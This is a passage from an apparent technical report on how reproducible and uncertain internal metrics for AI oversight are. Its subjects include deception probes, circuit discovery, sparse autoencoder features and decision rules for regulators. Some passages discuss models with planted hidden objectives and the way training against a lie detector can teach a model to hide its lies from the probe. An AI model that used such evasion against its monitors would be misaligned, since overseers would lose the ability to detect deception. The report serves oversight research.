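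Causal intervention tests whether the pattern a metric detects affects behaviour. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes models with planted objectives, one of which was to promote a fictional dessert brand. Suppressing the features associated with an objective cut its expression from 1.0 to 0.0, in steps as the suppression increased. This rules out the features being merely a by-product of the behaviour. Expression on the control prompts was 0.0 throughout, so this control can't show whether the suppression damaged the model in other ways.

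A metric can still be a good detector if intervening on the feature it measures fails to change the property, because a feature can indicate a property without causing it. But a developer who claims to have removed a hidden objective by suppressing a feature needs evidence that the suppression had that effect, which a high AUROC doesn't provide.

### When the metric becomes a target

A probe that passes all these checks may stop working once developers have a reason to lower its score. Training against the probe may make the model lie less, or it may make the model represent its lies in a form the probe doesn't detect. Both lower the score, so the training rewards them equally. Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave call these outcomes "honesty or evasion" in the title of their 2025 paper on training with lie detectors. Developers can also select for evasion unintentionally, by training ten versions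 of a model and releasing the one with the lowest score. Cooney and colleagues did not test their detectors under this kind of pressure, and they list this as a limitation.

The usual reply is to combine several lines of evidence, such as behavioural tests, a review of the training data and a probe that the developer never sees. If three methods each miss a hidden objective 20 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, all three miss it in 0.8 per cent of cases. If they fail in the same cases, the figure stays at 20 per cent. Two probes that both mistake obedience for honesty will tend to fail together, so adding a different kind of evidence will usually help more than adding another probe. Measuring how independent the methods are requires running all of them on the same models, including models that developers have optimised against one of them, and counting how often they fail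 together.

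## Repeating the measurement on other machines and by other analysts

A probe that detects the right property is still poor evidence if the regulator's laboratory reaches a different conclusion from the developer's. The simplest test keeps the model and the probe fixed and changes only how the computer runs them. A harder test gives the same model to another competent analyst, who chooses their own settings. Metrologists would count both as tests of reproducibility, but internal metrics have done much better on the first.

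### The same probe under other computing conditions

Computers round numbers, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But 0.4 + 0.4 gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101. Servers process several requests together in a batch, and on many graphics chips the batch size changes the order of the additions. Rounding also depends on the number format. Float32 stores each number in 32 bits, while float16 and bfloat16 use 16 bits and round more coarsely, bfloat16 about eight times as coarsely as float16. These differences slightly change h, the probe's input vector, for reasons unrelated to deception.

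In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) measured how much these changes matter. The study used three models with four to eight billion parameters (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B), batches of 4, 8 and 16 requests, and all three number formats. Khatri recorded activations at four depths, for the last token of the prompt and the 5th, 10th and 20th generated tokens. The 768 probes classified film reviews as positive or negative and text messages as spam or not. Khatri trained each probe under one set of conditions and tested it under the others.

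For probes that read the prompt, accuracy changed by at most 0.47 percentage points. For probes trained in float32 that read the last layer, Khatri then compared verdicts on the same examples in two runs. The table gives the percentage that changed.

| Token the probe reads | All examples | Both runs had generated the same text | The runs had generated different text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the prompt | 0.08 | – | – |
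| 5th generated token | 0.87 | 0.12 | 3.75 |
| 10th generated token | 1.64 | 0.13 | 7.48 |
| 20th generated token | 2.76 | 0.15 | 12.87 |

On identical prompts, 0.076 per cent of verdicts changed, or about one in 1,300. When the text differed, the figure reached 12.9 per cent. The models in this study always chose the token with the highest score. Two tokens often have nearly the same score, so a small rounding difference can change which one is chosen. After that, the rest of the text may differ too. In bfloat16, changing only the batch size altered the first generated token in 2.1 per cent of cases, and by the 20th token the two runs differed in 25 per cent.

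The same change altered only 0.14 per cent of probe verdicts at the prompt. A probe has a single boundary, and few examples lie close enough to it for rounding to change the verdict. So when a verdict changes during generation, it is usually because the probe is reading a different response. The dealer's assistant might deny the accident in one run and dodge the question in another, and a good probe should score those responses differently.

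Accuracy figures don't show most of these changes. If a probe is right about 90 of 100 replies in both runs, but about a partly different 90, its accuracy stays the same while individual verdicts change. Khatri observed roughly this pattern at the 20th token, where 6,671 verdicts changed in one direction and 6,813 in the other, so accuracy moved by only 0.31 points on average and the AUROC by 0.05. A regulator who wants to know how well a probe works in general can accept these changes, but a customer whose complaint rests on one verdict may not be able to. Khatri recommends reporting how often individual verdicts agree.

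A laboratory can remedy this fairly easily by storing the assistant's reply and running the model over the stored text, instead of asking the model to answer again. It can also use software whose rounding doesn't depend on the batch size, or use float32. When Khatri changed only the batch size in float32, no token changed, and neither did any of 201,960 verdicts. That result comes from particular chips and software, so a laboratory would have to confirm it on its own equipment. Khatri excluded the float16 runs of Gemma because the model's activations grew too large for the format and turned into invalid values.

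The study leaves out several things that matter for a deception probe. Khatri trained each probe only once, so the results don't show how much the verdicts would change with a different random seed (the number that sets the random starting values). Commercial servers often use larger batches than the study did, and the biggest model it tested had eight billion parameters. Spam is easier to recognise than deception. Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive because they must keep false alarms very low on harder cases, where more scores lie near the threshold.

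### Fitting the probe again

Khatri's tests used the same probe throughout. A second analyst who fits a new one has to choose the training examples, and *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* measured how much such choices matter for deception probes. The researchers varied the pair of instructions that told the model to be honest or deceptive, the set of factual statements, the tokens and the layer. The instructions accounted for 70.6 per cent of the variance in AUROC, compared with 2.7 per cent for the layer, 2.5 per cent for the statements and 0.6 per cent for the tokens. With a different set of statements as the baseline, the instructions again accounted for about 71 per cent.

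These shares depend on which options the researchers tried, so they don't contradict Moustafa and colleagues, who saw large differences between two layers. Even so, a specification of the dealer's probe could include the layer, the tokens and the threshold and still leave out the most important choice. The developer can avoid this problem by giving the other laboratory w and b. That laboratory can then repeat the measurement without rebuilding the probe, much as an inspector can test a shop scale without building a second one.

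### Another analyst looks for the circuit

A circuit depends far more on the analyst's choices. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked whether two analysts with the same model and software would file compatible statements if providers included circuits in the technical documentation that Annex IV of the AI Act requires.

Mahale used GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, and a task that researchers have studied intensively. Given "When Ann and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a bag to", the model should continue with "Ann". A circuit for this task is a subset of the model's 32,491 internal connections. To find one, an analyst has to make seven choices:

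| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| How the search scores each connection | 7 |
| What to put in place of a removed connection's value, such as zero or an average | 7 |
| How to alter the prompts used for comparison | 4 |
| How to measure whether the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour | 4 |
| How well it has to do so | 3 |
| How to word the prompts | 2 |
| Random seed, which selects the prompts | 5 |

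Every option came from a published implementation. Two of the replacement methods don't use altered prompts, so there were 18,480 valid combinations, which Mahale calls specifications. Mahale registered the analysis plan before running them. One of the seven scoring methods then crashed in the software library's code, which left 15,840 specifications. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the threshold and 8,279 did not.

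A fixed program, with no language model involved, turned each circuit into a short statement. In the main version, the statement says whether the circuit lies mostly in the early, middle or late layers, and whether it is sparse, moderate or distributed. That allows nine statements. Mahale then calculated the flip rate, the chance that two different specifications lead to different statements:

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1))

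N is the number of specifications and n_c is the number that lead to statement c. Suppose ten analysts examine a model. Five conclude that the behaviour arises in the early layers, three say the middle layers and two say the late layers. There are 10 × 9 = 90 ways to pick a first and a second analyst. The two agree in 5 × 4 + 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 28 of these, so F, the share of pairs that disagree, is 1 − 28/90, or 69 per cent.

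Mahale's flip rate was 73.2 per cent, against a maximum of about 89 per cent with nine possible statements. The most common statement was "early layers, distributed", which 41.1 per cent of specifications produced, followed by "late layers, sparse", at 28.5 per cent. Two providers using the same model and software could therefore file opposite accounts. Mahale also tried simpler statements for people affected by a decision, who can ask for an explanation under Article 86. Even with only two possible statements, 39.5 per cent of pairs disagreed.

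Different circuits might still do the same job. Mahale checked this by comparing which examples each circuit got right, and the circuits were not interchangeable. Pairs of circuits agreed on 60 per cent of examples, but chance alone would produce almost all of that agreement. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.015. The median pair also shared just 4 per cent of its connections.

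### When a statement is fit to file

Mahale proposes a rule for deciding when such a statement is stable enough for a regulator. Let π* be the share of specifications that lead to the most common statement, and α the tolerance. The statement is "filable" if

π* ≥ 1 − α

Mahale considered tolerances of 5, 10 and 20 per cent, which require shares of at least 95, 90 and 80 per cent. The share was 41.1 per cent, below all three. Under the proposed procedure, a provider lists every choice that a competent analyst could defend, with a citation for each, so the regulator never has to decide which choice is correct. The provider also publishes the program that writes the statements and reports π*, F and how many specifications produced nothing.

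That makes the rule practical, but it is more lenient than it looks. If eight of the ten analysts say "early" and two say "late", π* is 80 per cent and the statement passes at the loosest tolerance. Yet F is 1 − 58/90, so 36 per cent of pairs of analysts disagree. The provider also draws up the list, so it can raise π* by leaving out a method that tends to give a different answer. The statements can also all be wrong in the same way, like readings from a miscalibrated scale.

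### Why fixing one choice isn't enough

A standard that prescribed only one of the seven choices would leave the flip rate high, because the other six would still vary. Prescribing the measure of how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour would help most, but it would lower the rate only from 73.2 to 59.4 per cent. Prescribing any other choice would leave it at 70 per cent or more. Regulators who went by circuit size could easily prescribe the wrong choice, because differences in size came mostly from how the analyst replaced removed values and altered the prompts, and hardly at all from the measure that mattered most for the statement.

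Circuit size strongly affects the flip rate. When Mahale compared only circuits with the same number of connections, the rate fell to 27.5 per cent. Randomly chosen circuits, compared the same way, had a flip rate of 42.3 per cent. The search therefore finds something real about the model, but the resulting statements aren't stable enough to file.

Mahale's breakdown by size makes both figures less clear-cut. More than a third of the circuits had 5,000 or 10,000 connections, and all of these led to a single statement. Random circuits that large also agree perfectly because they touch every component of the model. This agreement may therefore be weak evidence of how the model works. At smaller sizes, the flip rate for discovered circuits ranged from 34 to 58 per cent. They were more stable than random ones up to 200 connections, but less stable from 500 to 2,000. Their overall advantage comes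 mainly from circuits with ten connections, which make up about a third of the total.

Those tiny circuits are a weak point of the study, because the smallest got only about half of the examples right and a careful analyst might have discarded them before writing any statement. Mahale's grid also gives every combination equal weight, while real analysts tend to copy each other's settings. For both reasons, 73 per cent is probably too high an estimate of how often two careful analysts would disagree. It could also be too low, since the library doesn't include every method that an analyst could defend.

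Mahale acknowledges the other limits. The study covers one small model and one task. Mahale also chose how to translate circuits into statements, though other ways of dividing circuits by size gave flip rates between 70 and 77 per cent, and omitting size from the statement gave 57 per cent. One of the four measures of how well a circuit works rarely rejected any, and it supplied 52 per cent of the circuits instead of a quarter. Mahale has registered a replication on Pythia-160m but had not run it when the paper appeared. That model is also small, so the replication won't show what happens in the models regulators worry about.

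### Several right answers or a noisy method

Analysts may find different circuits because several circuits explain the behaviour equally well, or because the search is noisy. Better methods can reduce the noise, but they give analysts no basis for choosing between circuits that fit equally well.

Researchers call the first problem non-identifiability. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) demonstrated it on a network small enough to test every possible circuit. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. On average, each circuit had about 536 valid interpretations as a set of logic gates. When they widened the layers from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a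 network on several tasks at once reduced the number.

These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may behave differently. They also note that having several explanations may be fine if the goal is only to predict or control the model. A provider that has to describe the general logic of its system, however, can't sensibly file two contradictory accounts. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that alternative circuits in real language models are common when a model is unsure of its answer and less common when it is confident. It also reports that two standard ways of disabling neurons, setting them to zero or giving them values from other inputs, led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons.

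Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, studied the noise. They drew 100 new data sets at random from the original examples, searched for a circuit in each, and measured how much the circuits overlapped:

overlap = connections in both circuits / connections in either circuit

The overlap between circuits averaged 0.56 across three models and three tasks. Rewording the prompts instead gave an overlap of 0.80. Circuits in Llama-3.2-1B were less stable than those in the smaller GPT-2, which is discouraging for using the method on much larger models. Changing the settings could have a far bigger effect. On one task, one combination of settings produced a circuit whose overlap with the typical circuit was 0.09.

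Even when calculated exactly, a connection's effect varied from prompt to prompt by about half its average. Researchers usually approximate the effect because the exact calculation is too slow for most purposes, and the approximated effect often varied by more than its average. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if the average overlap exceeds 0.8 across at least 100 resampled data sets. They also stress that unstable results don't prove non-identifiability, since some of the noise may be avoidable.

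*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) presents a modified search method, CEAP. In models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, CEAP found more similar circuits across different samples of the same data than the usual method did, and its circuits reproduced the models' behaviour about as well. The paper also reports that differently worded templates for the same task activate distinct circuits, so an analyst who mixes templates may be averaging over several mechanisms.

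### A contradiction between published circuits

Analysts also disagree outside artificial grids. Lan and colleagues give the example of two conflicting studies of small networks with one hidden layer, trained to combine shuffles. For example, a network receives two shuffles of five objects and has to output the single shuffle equivalent to doing one after the other. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that networks solve this with representation theory, a branch of mathematics that turns each shuffle into a matrix, so that multiplying two matrices combines two shuffles.

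Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the setup in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and came to a different conclusion. Except in the simplest case, they found no sign of matrix multiplication. Instead, almost every neuron sorted shuffles into sets called cosets, such as all shuffles that move the first object to the last place. The network could identify the answer from the sets that contained it. Stander and colleagues thought most of the earlier evidence fitted this account equally well.

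Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both teams had described individual neurons correctly but had not worked out exactly how the neurons combine. Wu and colleagues proposed an explanation that includes both teams' observations. To test it, they turned each explanation into a proof, in which a program uses the explanation, instead of trying every input, to calculate an accuracy that the network is certain to reach. Across 100 networks, the coset explanation never guaranteed an accuracy above zero. The new one guaranteed at least 95 per cent for 45 networks but nothing for about half. Wu and colleagues say they understand only about half of the networks they examined, all of which are tiny compared with a language model.

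Their result should also make regulators careful about evidence from interventions on a network, which is a common kind. Stander and colleagues had supported their explanation this way, for example by swapping the two inputs' internal codes, and the effects matched their predictions. Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on a network for which the coset explanation can't be right, and the results still favored that explanation. Failing such a test counts against an explanation, but passing it is weaker support than it seems.

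In response to such conflicts, Lan and colleagues call for auditing guidelines and continuous reviewing, in which researchers keep checking a finding after publication. A shared platform would collect replications, negative results and criticisms that are now scattered over forums and chat servers. Experts would turn the lessons from this material into guidelines, and auditors could trace each claim to the experiments and assumptions behind it.

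The proposal has precedents, such as the minimum reporting rules for microarray experiments in biology. Lan and colleagues want the guidelines to set only minimal requirements, and warn against treating them as a certificate of correctness or relying on them before testing them in practice. Such guidelines would probably make an analyst's choices easier to see, but getting two analysts to make the same choices would take something closer to a prescribed method.

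### Whether two sparse autoencoders find the same features

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) raise a similar problem because their training starts from random values. Two SAEs trained on the same activations with different seeds may learn different features. To compare them, researchers treat each feature as a direction in activation space. They usually count two features as the same if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7, where 1 means the directions are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

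Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that two SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 per cent of their features. On the much smaller Pythia 160M, two smaller SAEs shared 42 per cent. Even with nine SAEs, about 35 per cent of the features in any one appeared in none of the others.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) compared 96 SAEs trained on GPT-2 and found more overlap than Paulo and Belrose did. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other SAEs. About 52 per cent of features were stable, meaning that they reappeared at least 95 per cent of the time, and 10 per cent almost never reappeared. The two studies differ in several ways, but size probably explains some of the gap, since Paulo and Belrose found less overlap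 in larger SAEs and larger models.

Stability also depends on the type of SAE. Most of these SAEs were TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the most active features. An older type was much more stable (81 per cent of its features were stable) but reconstructed the activations less accurately. Longer training reduced the share of unstable features until it levelled off at about 8 per cent.

Gerasimov and colleagues offer some reassurance about the features that don't reappear. Many respond to word fragments or punctuation, and removing unstable features did far less damage than removing a quarter as many stable ones. As a group, the unstable features also covered much the same region of activation space in every SAE, although each SAE divided that region into different features. A metric that used the whole region might therefore be more reproducible than one that used a single feature.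 But unstable features were also active less often than stable ones, and a feature for deception may be rarely active too, so it could also be unstable.

A convincing label doesn't show that a feature is stable. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, automatic labelling could still give the features high scores, although few of them reappeared with another seed. A stability check would have revealed the problem, and it may not require dozens of training runs. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and Flint, 2026) reports that the stable features of a TopK SAE could be predicted from a single run. Features with many close neighbours were the most likely to reappear.

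If a developer publishes its SAE, another laboratory can compute the same feature's strength on the same reply, and the training seed no longer matters. But publishing the SAE doesn't let a regulator confirm that a model has no feature for a hidden objective, because the developer has searched only one of many possible lists of features. Paulo and Belrose found features with good explanations that appeared in only one SAE.

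### What a standard would have to fix

The metrics below run roughly from the most reproducible to the least. Each would need a standard to fix different things before the measurement.

| Internal metric | Agreement so far | What to fix in advance |
|---|---|---|
| A given probe on a stored reply | About one verdict in 1,300 changed on identical text | Model weights, w, b, layer, tokens, threshold, exact text and number format |
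| A given probe on newly generated replies | Nearly 3 per cent of verdicts changed by the 20th token | The same, plus software whose rounding doesn't depend on the batch |
| A feature from a newly trained SAE | 30 to 75 per cent of features reappeared in the main experiments | The SAE itself, or a minimum stability across seeds |
| A newly fitted probe | AUROC depended mostly on the training instructions | Instructions, labelled examples and fitting procedure |
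| A circuit | Statements differed for 27 to 73 per cent of pairs | All seven choices, circuit size, a minimum accuracy and the translation into a statement |

The middle rows are hard to rank because nobody has measured them on the same scale, but the first and last rows differ widely. A probe with published weights, applied to stored text, could probably meet the Commission's demand for reproducible tests now, at least for models of the size that Khatri studied, while a circuit could not.

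A standard can make even circuits reproducible by prescribing every choice, as the Rockwell test does for hardness. But the committee that writes the standard would have to explain why its procedure deserves more trust than thousands of others that give different results. If the standard leaves some choices open, laboratories would have to include the resulting variation in their stated uncertainty.

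Most of this evidence comes from single teams that varied their own settings. Comparisons between laboratories would also reveal misunderstood instructions and software errors. A first comparison for the deception probe would take little work. Several laboratories could receive the same weights, probe and few hundred stored replies, and report a verdict on each reply.

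## Stating the uncertainty and deciding against a threshold

Two laboratories that run the same probe over the same stored replies will probably agree on nearly every verdict, but both could be wrong about which replies are deceptive. A regulator should be able to learn from an uncertainty statement how far wrong they could be. Both the verdict on a single reply and any figure for how well the probe works in general, such as the AUROC, need an uncertainty statement.

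### Uncertainty in a single verdict

For the car dealer's probe, the five sources of uncertainty that Bilson and colleagues list would look like this:

| Source | For the dealer's probe |
|---|---|
| Training data | Labellers make mistakes about which training replies are lies |
| Class assignment | A lie and an honest mistake can produce nearly the same activations |
| Choice of model | The analyst picked logistic regression and averaged over tokens, but could have picked something else |
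| Parameters | Other training replies or another random seed would have given a different w and b |
| New inputs | The activations for the reply in question vary slightly with the computer and number format |

More training data would make the estimates of w and b more precise but wouldn't help with class assignment. If a lie and an honest mistake look the same at layer 40, the analyst needs other inputs, such as activations from another layer.

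To get a probability that reflects several of these sources of uncertainty, the analyst could refit the probe 100 times, each time with a different sample of training replies and a different labeller's judgements, and average the probabilities for the reply being assessed. If the average is 0.70, the result is "lie, with 70 per cent probability". This average does not reflect uncertainty about the choice of model unless the analyst varies the model too. Bilson and colleagues had the same problem with a neural network that detects an irregular heartbeat from a wearable sensor. They repeatedly switched off some of its weights at random to see how much its result depended on the fitted parameters, but this did not capture uncertainty about the type of model.

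Confidence, the probability of the most likely category, is distinct from uncertainty, which should be zero when confidence is 100 per cent. Several statistics meet that condition but give different values. For a verdict with 75 per cent confidence, the entropy is 0.81, while a statistic that uses only the most likely category gives 0.50. A standard would have to specify which statistic to use or require the probabilities themselves.

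Probabilities are also more useful than verdicts for further calculations. Suppose a probe gives 90 of the assistant's replies a 2 per cent probability of being lies and another ten a 70 per cent probability. Counting verdicts gives ten lies. Adding up the probabilities gives 8.8, and adding up p(1 − p) gives a variance of about 3.9. The analyst can therefore report roughly 9 ± 4 lies, where 4 is twice the standard uncertainty. This assumes that the probabilities are right and that the errors are independent of each other.

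### A budget for an AUROC

An AUROC is a number, so the ordinary rules for quantities apply to it. They come from the GUM, whose current text is JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008); JCGM is the joint committee of metrology organisations that maintains it. For independent contributions, the rule is

u_c = √( Σ (c_i u_i)² )

Here u_i is the standard uncertainty of one contribution, and the sensitivity coefficient c_i is how much the result changes when the corresponding input changes by one unit. Piano describes the table usually used to present the calculation, called an uncertainty budget.

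The budget below is for a deception probe with a measured AUROC of 0.97. All its numbers are invented. Each uncertainty is already in units of AUROC, so every c_i is 1.

| Contribution | Standard uncertainty | Share of the variance | How a laboratory could estimate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling of test replies | 0.010 | 9 per cent | Resample the replies in the test set |
| Random seed | 0.005 | 2 per cent | Refit the probe with other seeds |
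| Choice of test set | 0.030 | 80 per cent | Test on several sets with different kinds of lie |
| Layer | 0.010 | 9 per cent | Repeat the analysis at other defensible layers |

The squares add up to 0.001125, so u_c is about 0.034. The sum leaves out number format and batch size because their effect on stored text seems tiny.

The uncertainty budget shows where more work would most reduce u_c. Using 150 deceptive and 150 honest replies would give a sampling uncertainty of roughly 0.010. Four times as many replies would halve that, but u_c would fall only from 0.034 to 0.032. Halving the uncertainty from the choice of test set would reduce u_c to 0.021. NIST's mixed models might help separate these contributions.

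The result is usually stated as y ± U, where U is twice u_c. Here that gives 0.97 ± 0.07, or 0.90 to 1.04, but an AUROC can't exceed 1. The same problem arises in chemistry, where a purity can't exceed 100 per cent. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), the GUM series' document on conformity assessment, says that a normal distribution is unreasonable when an estimate lies within a few standard uncertainties of such a limit.

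One remedy is to do the calculation on the logit scale, which has no upper end:

logit(A) = ln( A / (1 − A) )

An AUROC of 0.97 becomes 3.48 on the logit scale. Multiplying its uncertainty by the sensitivity coefficient 1/(A(1 − A)), which is about 34, gives an uncertainty of 1.15 on that scale. A regulator who wants to know how bad the probe could be needs only a lower bound. At 95 per cent confidence, this is 3.48 − 1.645 × 1.15 = 1.58, which converts back to an AUROC of 0.83. The conversion is rough when the uncertainty is as large as the distance between the AUROC and its maximum of 1, as it is here, so the second decimal place of 0.83 doesn't mean much.

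### The intervals that researchers publish

No published probe appears to come with an uncertainty budget that covers all four contributions. Researchers usually state one, most often sampling. They estimate it with a bootstrap, which means drawing many new samples from the test set, with repeats allowed, and computing the AUROC for each.

*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) gives such an interval for every AUROC. Its test sets contain a correct and a wrong version of each medical fact. The bootstrap resamples whole facts, which keeps the two versions together. Resampling them separately would treat related statements as independent.

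*Readable but Not Controllable* (2026), a study of medical hallucinations, reports an AUROC interval of 0.837 to 0.848 for a detector that reads Llama-3.1's activations on the prompt, and 0.857 to 0.868 for one that reads them at the start of the answer. The estimates are stable under resampling, as the paper says, but the two intervals don't overlap, so the choice of token changed the AUROC by more than either interval allows for.

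*Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* (2025) reports standard deviations of the AUROC over five splits of the same data, with one standard deviation as small as 0.0015. A regulator could easily mistake this variation between splits for the uncertainty of the probe.

The choice of test set can matter far more. *From Signals to Transfer* (2026) describes a linear probe trained on 256 examples about biographies. Its AUROC was 0.78 (standard error 0.02) on similar biographies but averaged 0.62 on eight other test sets, which covered subjects such as books and cities. That drop is nearly eight times the standard error. Across the eight sets, the AUROC ranged from 0.56 to 0.66, with a standard deviation of about 0.035, some of which is sampling noise. An entry of 0.030 for the choice of test set is therefore not excessive.

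The closest thing to a published uncertainty budget is in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, by Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026). They fitted probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, training 100 versions of each from different seeds and keeping the one that did best on a validation set. Their 95 per cent interval shows how much the test error might change if they repeated this procedure. They calculated it on the logit scale by simulating the selection 20,000 times. For a language model that does the same job, they instead calculated the uncertainty in its error rate that comes from using a finite test set.

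They then combined the two classifiers. The probe decides most cases and refers the roughly 8 per cent it is unsure about to the language model, so

combined error ≈ 0.92 × probe error + 0.08 × language model error

Kramár and colleagues combined the two uncertainties as the GUM prescribes for independent inputs, with 0.92 and 0.08 as the sensitivity coefficients. The probe's uncertainty does not account for the finite size of the test set, and neither uncertainty covers the choice of test set. The formula also uses the language model's average error, although cases that are hard for a probe may also be hard for a language model.

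### Errors that a budget misses

A longer uncertainty budget would still have gaps if the property being measured isn't clearly defined. OIML limits its procedures to properties defined in enough detail to have "an essentially unique true value". Deception doesn't meet that condition until someone decides, for example, whether a model playing a flat-earther is lying. A probe might have an AUROC of 0.97 if role-played statements count as lies and 0.80 if they don't. Reporting 0.89 with a wide interval would describe neither property. The analyst has to choose a definition or report a result for each.

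Dependent errors are easier to handle in principle. Piano gives the full rule, which adds a term for every pair of contributions that vary together:

u_c² = Σ c_i² u_i² + 2 Σ c_i c_j cov(X_i, X_j)

The second sum counts each pair once. If the best layer depends on the kind of lie, the layer and the test set aren't independent. A correlation of 0.5 between them raises u_c in the invented budget from 0.034 to 0.038. If all four contributions were perfectly correlated, u_c would be 0.055. To estimate the correlations, a laboratory has to vary the contributions jointly, which takes many more runs than varying them one at a time.

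Some shared errors never show up as scatter. If the same language model labelled both the training and test replies, and it mistakes evasive answers for lies, the probe will learn that mistake and be marked correct for it on the test. This raises the AUROC and may narrow the interval.

The largest errors probably come from differences between the test and real use. Bilson and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise forest, cropland and other land cover in satellite images from June 2020. It misclassified 1.2 per cent of the pixels from that date that were not used in training, and 5.7 per cent of pixels from a year later. Its stated uncertainty also rose, but remained low. The classifier had no means of measuring how far the new images differed from the old ones.

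Kramár and colleagues found a much larger effect. A simple linear probe, which averages its scores over all tokens, missed 13.69 per cent of attacks in short prompts but 99.13 per cent when the request was buried in a very long prompt. Resampling the short prompts could not have predicted this. Developers can reduce the effect of such a shift once they know about it. A more elaborate probe that was also trained on long prompts missed only 1.34 per cent. A budget can include only the shifts that someone has thought to test for.

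### Deciding whether a probe passes

Suppose a regulator requires deception probes to have an AUROC of at least 0.95. The developer in the example has measured 0.97. Whether the probe passes depends on the decision rule, which defines how to account for the uncertainty.

Under simple acceptance, the probe passes because 0.97 is above 0.95. OIML also calls this rule "shared risk", because the developer and the people who rely on the probe share the consequences of wrong decisions. When a measured value is at the limit, the chance of a wrong decision is about 50 per cent. Here, the probability that the true AUROC is at least 0.95 is about 68 per cent on the logit scale, so there is roughly a one in three chance that the regulator would be approving a probe below the minimum.

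To reduce that chance, the regulator can set the pass mark for measured values above the minimum, leaving a gap called a guard band. In one widely used standard for machined parts, the guard band equals U, which keeps the probability of accepting a bad part at or below 2.3 per cent. For the probe, this would put the pass mark at 0.95 + 0.07 = 1.02, which no probe can reach. Calculating the guard band on the logit scale, with 95 per cent confidence, puts the pass mark at about 0.992. The developer's lower bound of 0.83 is far below 0.95, so the developer hasn't shown that the probe meets the minimum.

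A guard band can also lie on the other side of the limit. OIML's example is a police radar with a relative standard uncertainty of 2 per cent. Where the speed limit is 100 km/h, the police should issue a ticket only at a measured 107 km/h or more if they want to be 99.9 per cent sure that the driver was speeding. An authority that wanted to penalise a developer for a bad probe might need similar evidence. If the uncertainty on the logit scale stays at 1.15, the three rules work out as follows:

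| Decision rule | The probe passes with a measured AUROC of | Who bears more of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Simple acceptance | 0.95 or more | Shared |
| Guard band above the minimum | About 0.992 or more | The developer, whose good probe may fail |
| Guard band below the minimum | More than about 0.74 | The public, which may rely on a bad probe |

Between 0.74 and 0.992, the developer can't prove that the probe is good enough and the authority can't prove that it isn't, so the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. If a developer follows a cited harmonised standard under the AI Act, that burden falls on the authority.

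OIML treats the choice of limits as a business or policy decision because it depends on the consequences of a wrong decision. A regulator might allow simple acceptance for a probe that only selects conversations for people to read, but require a guard band for one that supports an absence claim. If most of the probes that developers submit have a true AUROC close to 0.95, any rule will lead to many wrong decisions.

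Better measurement narrows the disputed range. To pass with a measured 0.97 and 95 per cent confidence, the developer would need a combined uncertainty of about 0.009, which is less than the sampling uncertainty alone in the example. An easier way to pass is to omit sources of uncertainty. If the developer reported only the sampling uncertainty, the lower bound would be 0.954 on the ordinary scale, which passes, but 0.948 on the logit scale, which fails. A regulator therefore has to specify which contributions an uncertainty budget must include and how to calculate the bound.

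Testing bodies don't all treat uncertainty the same way. UKAS's *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), guidance from Britain's accreditation body, has an appendix on why simple acceptance criteria alone can't define a valid decision rule. OIML likewise notes that simple acceptance usually requires the uncertainty to be small enough. One such rule, for checking measuring instruments, limits U to a third of the maximum permissible error. In the probe example, U is larger than the whole range from 0.95 to 1.

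TÜV Rheinland's *Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2022) specifies simple acceptance unless a standard or a customer requires another rule. Under this rule, the company neither accounts for measurement uncertainty nor states it in the test report. If a future standard for probes specified a minimum AUROC but no decision rule, a certificate could record a pass without showing how close the result was to the minimum.

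### When deception is rare

A probe that clearly exceeds the minimum can still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose it catches 97 per cent of deceptive replies and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest ones, and that one reply in 1,000 is deceptive. Out of 100,000 replies, the expected numbers are:

| | Deceptive | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 97 | 999 |
| No alarm | 3 | 98,901 |

Only 97 of the 1,096 alarms, or about 9 per cent, are correct. The AUROC doesn't reflect this because, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) points out, it doesn't depend on how common each class is. If half the replies were deceptive, the AUROC would be the same, but 99 per cent of the alarms would be correct.

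The same problem affects the class probabilities that Bilson and colleagues recommend. Researchers often train probes on equal numbers of deceptive and honest replies. If such a probe gives a reply a 70 per cent probability of being a lie, that figure assumes that lies and honest replies are equally common, and the odds are 7 to 3. If only one reply in 1,000 is a lie, the lower base rate multiplies those odds by 1/999, and the probability falls to about 0.2 per cent. A regulator therefore needs the laboratory to report the assumed base rate along with the 70 per cent.

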